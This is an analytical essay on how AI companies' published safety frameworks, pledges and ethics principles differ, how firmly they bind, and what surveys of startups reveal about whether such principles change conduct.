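# AI Companies' Ethical and Safety Commitments: How They Differ, How They Are Tested and Why They Weaken

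## What AI companies promise and what it means to keep a promise

AI companies publish statements about what they will and will not do with their technology. A ten-person startup that sells hiring software may have a web page on fairness. Anthropic and OpenAI, which train some of the most capable general-purpose models, publish long policies on when they would hold a model back. All of these statements count as commitments, whether or not a court could enforce them.

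The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remain voluntary, although the European Union, South Korea and California have begun to write some of them into law. Customers, employees and governments therefore rely on companies' own promises. They have reason to ask whether those promises differ in substance from one company to another, and whether any of them changes what a company does when keeping it would hurt the business.

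### The forms a commitment takes

The loosest form of commitment is a set of AI principles, a short list of values that a company says guide its work. Google's 2018 list, for example, included avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Principles state general aims, and the company decides what counts as following them.

A use restriction is a rule for customers. Meta, for example, has barred users of its Llama models from military applications. The company's own commitment is to enforce the rule by looking for violations and cutting off violators.

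Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a named measure if a model can do some dangerous thing. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm counts as "critical", and the company promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. A promise to halt development is a pause commitment. Small companies can make them too. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, said it would add safeguards or halt development if its models exceeded set scores on capability tests.

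Companies also make pledges to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, agreed to eight promises at the White House. These include security testing before release and public reporting of what systems can and cannot do, according to the official fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Eight more companies signed up that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East went further. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and in the extreme committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.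 The newest pledge dates from September 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

Finally, a company can build a promise into its legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. How tightly this duty binds the directors depends on corporate law and on who owns the shares.

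### Six questions to put to a promise

A long commitment can still leave a company free to do as it likes. Six questions help show how much freedom the company has given up.

Promises differ in how specific they are. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, but it is hard to say what research budget would clearly break that promise. In February 2026, Anthropic set a much narrower goal. By January 1, 2027, it would have an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic reported the goal complete in October 2026, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This was the company's own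 assessment, but the goal was specific enough for readers to know what was being assessed.

Some promises always apply, while others apply only under certain conditions. The Seoul signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk, but each company defines its own. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also has a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

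It then matters who decides whether the trigger has been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model as a result. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

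Promises differ in how much a company must give up to keep them. The last of the eight White House promises was to develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, which an AI company can do by carrying on with its business. Meta's framework, by contrast, rules out releasing a model that Meta rates as high risk, so keeping to it could mean giving up a product that Meta has already paid to train.

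AI companies can change their commitments after making them. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and only some of the changes were minor. The Seoul text also allows each company's approach to "evolve", as long as the company publicly explains why.

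Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of AI companies' safety frameworks and little public information on compliance. The Associated Press reported that some of the 2023 pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept the risk low.

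Wording alone can change the answers considerably. Suppose a startup sells software that picks job applicants for interview and is choosing between three pledges.

The vague version: "We build hiring software that treats everyone fairly."

The middling version: "We test our software for bias before each release and fix any serious problems."

The precise version reads, "Before each release, an independent auditor runs our software on 10,000 past applications. If the software selects men and women at rates more than three percentage points apart, we hold the release until the software passes a new test. The auditor publishes every result. We give customers 90 days' notice of any change to this pledge."

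| Question | Vague | Middling | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific? | "Fairly" could mean anything | Names an activity, but no measure of bias | Names the test, the measure and the limit |
| What triggers it? | Nothing in particular | A release, then a "serious" problem | A release, then a gap above three points |
| Who decides? | The company | The company | The auditor measures and the rule settles the rest |
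| What does it cost? | Nothing | Some staff time, perhaps a repair | The auditor's fee and possibly a late release |
| How easily changed? | No need to change it | By editing a web page | After 90 days' notice |
| Can outsiders check? | No | Only if the company shares its results | Yes, from the published results |

Precision makes a promise easier to check, but usually by making it narrower. The precise version covers sex but not age, race or disability, so the startup could keep it and still sell a discriminatory product. Whoever picks the 10,000 applications also has a lot of influence over the result.

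### Cheap talk, costly signals and decoupling

Economists' explanation of why cost matters began with Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973), which imagines employers who cannot tell productive workers from unproductive ones. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, and that the effort of earning a diploma is equivalent to losing 0.75 in wages for the productive worker and 1.5 for the unproductive one. If employers pay 2 to people with diplomas and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker will earn a diploma, because 2 minus 0.75 is 1.25, which is more than 1. The unproductive worker would be left with only 0.5, so is better off taking the lower wage. Employers can therefore use the diploma to tell them apart, even if nobody learned anything on the course.

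A costly signal works because it costs the wrong type more than the right type. If both workers paid 0.75 for the diploma, both would get one, and employers could not use it to tell them apart. The precise hiring pledge passes this test reasonably well, since a startup with fair software pays only the auditor's fee, while one with biased software also misses its release date.

The vague pledge is closer to cheap talk, a statement that insincere companies can make as easily as sincere ones. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In their best-known example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and a listener tries to guess it. The adviser wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is small, the adviser can still credibly indicate roughly where the number lies, such as "low" or "high". If it is a quarter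 or more, no message carries any information and the listener does best to ignore them all. Cheap talk can therefore be informative, but only when the two sides want nearly the same thing. The interests of AI companies and their customers differ, because customers want to buy from careful companies and even careless companies want the sale.

AI companies have plenty to gain from looking careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, which he takes as evidence of a "race to the top". If he is right about the recruits, though, a company could also attract them by advertising the practice and doing less of it than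 it claims, at least until they joined and saw what it actually did.

Sociologists call that gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures society expects of them to earn legitimacy, then shield their everyday work from those structures because following them would get in the way. This can happen without anyone lying. A startup's founders may believe every word of their fairness page while its engineers, working to a deadline, have never opened it. Cheap talk leaves readers unable to tell what a promise is worth, while decoupling happens inside the company and can stop even a sincere promise from affecting its work.

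### Kept, broken, revised or never tested

At any time, a commitment is in one of four states: the company has given something up to keep it, the company has broken it, the company revised it before it applied, or nothing has happened yet that would test it.

The last of these is easy to mistake for success. Meta promises to stop developing any model that it rates as a critical risk. Until Meta gives a model that rating, the promise doesn't constrain anyone, and outsiders can't learn from Meta's unbroken record what it would do. Promises that require almost no sacrifice to keep also belong in this category.

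Breaches can be small. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. It judged the added risk to be minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That argument may well be correct, but the company still missed a deadline and then moved it. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

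The Seoul pledge is easier to test, since a signatory either published a safety framework or did not. The deadline was February 2025. As of December 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

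People disagree most about commitments that a company revises before they come due. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". A sympathetic reader sees a company correcting a rule before it could do damage, while a sceptic sees a company dropping a commitment before it had to act on it. Both readings fit the text, and the company did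 not break its word under either.

Clear cases of a company keeping a promise at its own expense are hard to find, because it is often uncertain how much the company lost and whether it acted because of the promise. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows instructions and human values). A delay like that should be expensive, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had triggered it. The company may therefore have lost less than it seems, and it may not have been keeping an earlier promise.

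### The missing comparison

Even when a company keeps a promise to its obvious disadvantage, that does not prove the promise had any effect, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. For example, part of the purpose of the six-week delay was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Those weights are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, and a company with no safety policy might have wanted the six weeks for that reason.

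Comparing companies that made a promise with companies that did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the promise's effect. Suppose 60 of 100 startups have published a fairness pledge. Of those 60, 45 (75%) test their products for bias, while only 10 of the other 40 (25%) do. The pledge appears to have a large effect. But if all 45 were already testing and wrote their pledges to describe what they did anyway, the pledges caused none of the testing. A customer could still use the pledge as a sign that a startup is more likely than most to test.

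With many commitments, it is hard to tell whether the promise changed what the company did, because companies like to promise what they already do. The Seoul signatories, for example, affirmed that they would implement "current best practices". A company may also publish a framework in the same year that a new law starts to look likely or a big customer starts asking questions, and any of these could explain a change in its conduct.

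Researchers have partial substitutes for the comparison they cannot make. They can follow one company before and after it adopts a commitment, though other things will also have changed. They can give randomly chosen managers a set of principles and see whether they decide differently from managers who got none. This deals with the selection problem, but a decision in a survey puts no real money at risk. Internal records may show that someone wanted to release a product, that a colleague pointed to the policy, and that the release was then delayed. Such records come closest to direct evidence that a promise changed a decision, but companies seldom let outsiders see them.

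## Comparing the texts: how far published commitments differ

AI companies' short lists of principles are similar, but their safety frameworks differ much more, including on how much danger would make a company stop.

### Principles that read alike

Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, searched for AI principles at more than 8,700 firms that develop AI. They found 125 sets from 2018 to 2022, or about one for every 70 firms. Using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document deals with each group, they found that the 125 texts overlapped heavily. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had found a similar convergence in "The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" (2019), a review of 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies,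 although those documents differed on what values such as fairness meant in practice.

A customer choosing between two startups will therefore learn little from reading their principles, since both probably promise fairness, transparency and privacy. But topic modelling may make the texts look more alike than they are, because it identifies subjects and largely misses how firmly a company commits itself. "We will publish the result of every bias test" and "we believe in openness about bias" cover the same subject, but only the first gives a customer something to check.

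Whether a firm publishes principles at all may be more informative. Ahmed and Jia matched their collection to more than 200 million American job postings, and to patents and research papers. A one-unit rise in their measure of postings for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. The absolute change is small, since a firm at the average rate of 1.4% would move to about 1.7%.

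The link came mainly from firms hiring in deep learning, where researchers were scarcest, and a firm's AI patents did not predict whether it had principles. Ahmed and Jia conclude that AI scientists care about responsible AI and can choose their employers, so firms adopt principles to attract them. This fits Amodei's account of what recruits can get companies to do. But firms that do a lot of AI research also tend to be better known, and may have published principles because journalists and regulators were watching. If firms do adopt principles to attract recruits, they have more reason to make them appealing than strict.

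### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, setting limits and measuring against them, reducing risks, and governance.

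Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A score of 34% is not a failing grade, because the scorers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

On the criterion for stopping, for example, a company gets full marks only if it commits to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards are good enough. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%.

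No company scored more than 50%. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised to halt development at its critical threshold but did not promise to withdraw released models. Anthropic promised to pause training but used weaker language about deployment. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI also scored 50%, although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were serious enough. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Cohere scored zero.

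The score for xAI is surprising because the scorers set out to give less credit for "may" than for "will". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded which elements the same twelve companies' policies contained. METR listed Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. The results differ partly because the SaferAI criterion also covers halts to deployment, which METR does credit to xAI. Still, careful readers of the same texts came close to opposite conclusions about two of the largest developers, so small differences in score don't mean much.

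The criterion on stopping makes up only 3.25% of the total, because it counts for 20% of a subsection that counts for 65% of one of the four areas. A company that went from no pause commitment to a perfect one would gain about three points, while oversight by boards and similar bodies is worth five. For readers who think the promise to stop is the most important part of a framework, the relevant score is the one for that criterion, not the total.

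Companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they are willing to accept. The scorers wanted both a size and a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no company that gave both. xAI named a size, more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave a probability, so readers can't tell from either framework whether a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a disaster from 10% to 2% would be good enough.

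Most companies also avoided firm commitments to the most burdensome steps, such as pausing development. They used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for these steps, and usually left the final decision to their executives.

Few of the frameworks included anyone independent who could object. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which a separate team inside the company checks that its procedures work. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, but the scorers could not tell whether the officer was meant to make risky decisions or to challenge them.

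Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, which suggests that firmer commitments are feasible. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would get 75% against a median of 20%. In setting limits and measuring against them, it would get only 39%, against 17%. They suggest that companies could copy much of good governance from banks and other industries, but that some of the necessary measurements may require methods nobody has invented.

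The 54% may overstate what leading developers would accept. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the top five developers, and a company gives up little by promising to stop at a capability level it is unlikely to reach. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Cohere's last place partly reflects a disagreement about which risks a framework should cover. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and argued that research on dangers such as self-replicating AI was still immature. The criteria mostly reward planning against catastrophes. A business that wanted a model to sort job applications might find Cohere's list more relevant than Anthropic's.

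The scores describe texts from 2025, several of which have since changed. The scorers read Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still contained its pause commitment, but Anthropic has since replaced that version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the other companies with new or updated frameworks, but found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI then began another rewrite, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 18 November it published a new framework for managing the safety of frontier models throughout their life cycle, according to a Chinese news report, InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

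Some companies now have two frameworks because laws have begun to refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California and EU law. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. Companies have a legitimate reason to separate the documents, because the legal definitions of catastrophic risk differ from their own. But the separation may also leave the most ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce.

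### The rules side by side

The comparison below covers the rules of six companies, including Magic, a much smaller developer than the others. The thresholds concern biological weapons, except for xAI's, which covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks in general.

| Company and text | Threshold | When it would stop | Who decides | Outside review | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
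| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Delays its most capable models in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also board and Trust | Yearly check of procedure; expert review of some risk reports | Yes, can tighten or loosen its duties |
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, until safeguards suffice | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee | Security audits and some testing of safeguards | Yes, may release a riskier model if a rival already has |
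| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | "Uplift in reference scenarios" for actors with low to medium resources | Has conditions for halting, but with much discretion | "Appropriate governance function" | Optional | Yes, may weigh its added risk against rivals' models |
| Meta (2025 text, since updated) | Model would "uniquely enable" an attack | "We will stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" | Yes, through the word "uniquely" |
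| xAI (August 2025 text, since updated) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | "May" shut a system down temporarily | Unclear | Optional | None reported |
| Magic (AGI Readiness Policy) | Non-expert could "synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | Adds safeguards or halts development above set test scores | Board approves changes to the tests | Experts advise on the tests | None reported |

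The thresholds look similar but use different baselines. To judge whether a model helps someone build a weapon, a company has to compare it with the help available elsewhere. The passages METR collected show that OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" implies a comparison with whatever else is available at the time. Suppose a rival releases a model that can coach a beginner through making a known pathogen, and all three companies then build equally capable models. The new models would probably cross the thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Meta could argue that its model added nothing new.

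OpenAI has the more orderly decision process on paper. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The full board can reverse a decision, but the leaders can act without the advisory group. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might be involved. The 2025 version replaced the names with the phrase in the table, so outsiders can no longer tell which bodies those might be.

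G42 made the firmest promise of the twelve on outside review, committing to have external auditors check every year whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promises a similar yearly check of its procedures. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for outside experts to criticise its risk reports in public. This expert review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

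Competitor clauses usually loosen a commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Clauses like this can loosen every company's standards together. Suppose each company allows itself to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After eight releases at that limit, the risk would have more than doubled, even though every company had followed its own rule. Companies can respond, as Anthropic did in arguing for its 2026 rewrite, that a pause by one careful developer may not make the public any safer.

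Anthropic's commitments also become stricter when its rivals have good safeguards. Besides promising to delay while it has a clear lead, it promises to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have the risk under control. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. If a close rival has weak safeguards, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, though this is probably also when a pause would hurt it most.

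None of the twelve companies was from China or the European Union. China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI had promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their comparison. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, so outsiders had no thresholds or stopping rules to compare for any of the four. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public cannot read.

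### Is vague wording prudent?

Companies have good reason to leave some details open, because nobody knows which tests will best reveal a dangerous ability in a model that does not exist yet, or which safeguards will work on it. Anthropic found it "overly rigid" to list in advance the controls that future models would need. It now aims to make a strong argument, in whatever form, that the risk is under control.

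Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard precision can be. The definition depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI progress, so Anthropic had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made research much faster while other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not count. A company that had tied a pause to an earlier, cruder definition might have paused needlessly or failed to pause when it should have.

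This is a good argument for flexibility about tests and safeguards, but companies are also vague about things that are well understood. They could name the person who makes the final decision or set up an internal audit without any advance in AI science. The governance scores also suggest this, since the best practice in the industry is far ahead of what most companies have written down.

Anthropic's policy shows that a company can set exact procedures while staying flexible about the science. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. At least 200 employees must receive the full report. In November 2026 the company also announced a trial, described by InfoQ, in which it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that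 advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants regulators to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic still has to judge which models advance the frontier, but after that everyone at the company knows when the waiting period ends.

Vague commitments also let a company put off the hardest decisions until it has the most to lose, with the model built and an expensive product ready to sell. There is no fixed standard for a "strong argument", and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It might be better for a company to set a provisional limit early, which it could still correct if it published its reasons before relying on the change.

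### Open-weight developers

Some developers, including Mistral and Meta, have published their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Such a developer could object that scoring systems like SaferAI's penalise openness. It cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded copy, block their requests or recall the model, and it has little reason to protect weights from theft once it has published them.

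The objection is right about some of the criteria. Those on security and safeguards against misuse, with their thresholds, make up about 12% of the total, or about 17% with the criteria on whether safeguards keep working over time. But an open-weight developer can do most of the rest as easily as anyone else, including working out how its models might cause harm and hiring an auditor.

Meta's results fit this pattern. It scored 10% on security measures and 25% on safeguards against misuse. Yet it had the best scores of all twelve companies for modelling how a catastrophe might happen and for watching for new risks after release, and it finished just above Google DeepMind.

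The objection is stronger for outside testing. Once the weights are public, any researcher with suitable hardware can repeat a company's tests, which is more access than most closed developers offer. Stelling and colleagues still gave Meta only 10% for having others replicate its evaluations, because they scored what companies had written in their frameworks. But this checking begins after release, when nobody can take the model back, so open-weight developers have a special reason to make firm promises about testing before release. Meta has published both weights and a framework, so openness alone does not explain why Mistral had published no framework.

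### Where the text and the company part ways

A company may do more than it has promised. OpenAI scored zero on internal audit and 50% on external audit, but in November 2026 it began to let four outside organisations work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anyone judging OpenAI by its 2025 framework would have missed this. Because OpenAI had never promised the arrangement, it could also end it without breaking a commitment.

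A company may also do less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its test results. The scorers took frameworks at face value, so a company could raise its score by adding promises it did not intend to keep.

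Even when a company follows its rules, the wording may not settle whether it made a good decision. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework allowed OpenAI to continue if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's own leaders decided what was sufficient, and an outsider would need to see their evidence to know whether they were right.

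## Surveys, interviews and experiments: whether principles change what startups do

Outsiders can compare companies' published promises, but they seldom see what happens when a promise conflicts with a sale. Several researchers have therefore asked founders and developers what they do. Most of this work on startups predates today's AI models, and nearly all of it relies on people describing their own conduct.

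### What founders reported in 2021

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups from January to March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. They contacted founders, chief technical officers and other executives at 3,790 startups worldwide, and 225 (6%) answered. The startups that answered were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, though almost half had fewer than eleven. The main results cover 160 of the 225.

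Of the 160, 93 (58%) had "a set of ethical AI principles". Ahmed and Jia found about one set for every 70 firms that develop AI, but they counted only principles that they could find in public. Bessen and colleagues did not define principles or ask whether the firm had published them, so a founder could answer "yes" because of a page in the staff handbook.

The survey also covered three sacrifices that startups might have made for their principles. Of the 93 startups with principles, 37 (40%) had turned down business because of them, 33 (35%) had stopped using some training data and 10 (11%) had dismissed an employee. More than half had done at least one of these. The percentages in the paper are lower (23%, 21% and 7%) because they include startups without principles.

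Two of these numbers are different elsewhere. *Ethics and AI Startups*, a summary by Bessen, Impink and colleagues on Boston University's website, gives 9% as the share of startups with principles that had turned down business and 30% as the share that had dismissed an employee. A chart in the 2022 paper has the same labels. The two labels are almost certainly swapped. Thirty percent of the 93 startups would be 28, but the paper's table has only 10 that had dismissed someone. Another chart in the paper, which divides the startups by region, also shows turning down business as the most common of the three actions and dismissal as the least common.

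A startup that turns down a customer gives up money, so the 37 refusals are some of the best evidence that principles can affect a young company's business. But a startup that refused one small contract counts the same as one that gave up its largest customer. The executives also had to judge whether the principles were the reason, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they reported might have happened anyway. The startups that reported giving up nothing may have ignored their principles, or may never have faced a conflict.

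A bigger problem is that the survey asked only startups with principles whether they had refused a customer on moral grounds, so nobody knows how many of the others had. If 40% of them had too, the principles might have made no difference.

Bessen and colleagues did ask every startup about four other actions. They found that 69% had hired a woman or someone from an under-represented minority as a programmer, 46% had considered diversity when choosing training data, 35% had sought expert advice on ethics and 27% had offered training on unconscious bias. The published version of the study, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), reports that startups with principles were more likely to do all four. This at least compares startups with and without principles, but it does not show that the principles came first.

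### Which startups adopt principles

Bessen and colleagues used regressions to compare startups of similar size and location. Those that collaborated with a technology firm to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those with experience of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were 24 points more likely.

Several explanations are plausible. A large technology firm may prefer to share data with startups that have principles, to limit its liability, or it may teach its partners about ethics through programmes for startups. Complying with the GDPR may give a startup staff and habits that make principles easier to adopt. But a founder who already takes ethics seriously may also win a cautious partner more easily, and Bessen and colleagues could not rule this out.

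They suggest that large technology firms set the norms that startups follow. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their question was about "other technology firms" and did not specify size. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) later found, in a larger set of responses, that 48% of startups had a data-sharing relationship, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

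Startups with data-sharing partners were also more likely to have given something up because of their principles. They were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business, 15 points more likely to have dropped training data and 10 points more likely to have fired someone. Part of each gap exists because a startup without principles could not report giving anything up for them. If 40% of startups with principles turn down business, a group that is 23 points more likely to have principles will be about 9 points more likely to turn down business for that reason alone. These startups may also act on their principles more often, which would explain the other 14 points.

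Startups with GDPR experience were 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data, and GDPR experience predicted neither of the other two sacrifices. But a startup counted as having GDPR experience if it had deleted data to comply with the law. Some executives may have reported the same deletion twice, once as GDPR compliance and once as a result of their principles. In those cases, the startup dropped the data because the law required it.

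The findings on investors are confusing. In the abstract of their working paper, Bessen and colleagues write that startups with earlier funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles. But in their main estimate, startups that had raised a Series A round (usually the first large round after seed funding) or a later one were 25 percentage points less likely to have them.

The positive result comes from a model that includes an interaction between two funding measures. Having any funding before the end of 2019 lowered the estimated chance of having principles by 47 points and institutional funding lowered it by 6, but the combination added 37. A startup with both was still about 16 points less likely to have principles than one with neither. Institutional funding went with more principles only among startups that already had funding by the end of 2019. Only 11% of the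 sample, or about 18 startups, had institutional funding, so a handful of different answers could have changed the result. Bessen and colleagues left the claim out of the published version's abstract.

One of their simpler comparisons, which may be more informative, showed that startups without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market. Those startups would lose the most by promising to give up unsuitable data, so they may have avoided making that promise.

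### The startups that did not answer

Since 94% of the startups did not answer, the true share with principles could be far from 58%. If startups with principles were twice as likely to answer as those without, the true share would be about 41%. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 26%. The bias may have been milder than this, because the questions on ethics came late in a long survey that also covered data and regulation. Many executives probably did not have ethics in mind when they decided whether to take part.

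Bessen and colleagues tried to correct for non-response using the economist James Heckman's method. They first estimated how likely different kinds of startup were to answer, and found that Californian startups were much less likely than others. They then added a term to their regressions that is larger for the kinds of startup that rarely answered. If the few Californian startups that took part were unusual, for example, this term should absorb some of the difference.

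The method works best with a factor that affects whether a startup answers but is unrelated to whether it has principles. Bessen and colleagues used age and location. Age is a poor choice because young startups made up 75% of those without principles but 56% of those with them.

They also weighted the startups so that those with and without principles were alike in age, size and whether they were based in the United States. The estimates barely changed. But the 23 points come from comparing startups with and without data-sharing partners, and the weighting did not make those two groups similar. Weighting also cannot adjust for a founder's interest in ethics, which business databases do not record. Even the full model for data sharing explained only about 3% of the variation in who had principles.

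These corrections also assume that every answer is accurate. One executive answered for each startup, often the founder, who may have written the principles and would probably like to think that the company follows them. Junior engineers at the same startups might have answered differently. In HEC Paris' *Rethinking AI Ethics Beyond Compliance* (2025), Impink says that startups' policies may still lack the oversight boards or audits that would encourage employees to follow them.

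### Principles, actions and later funding

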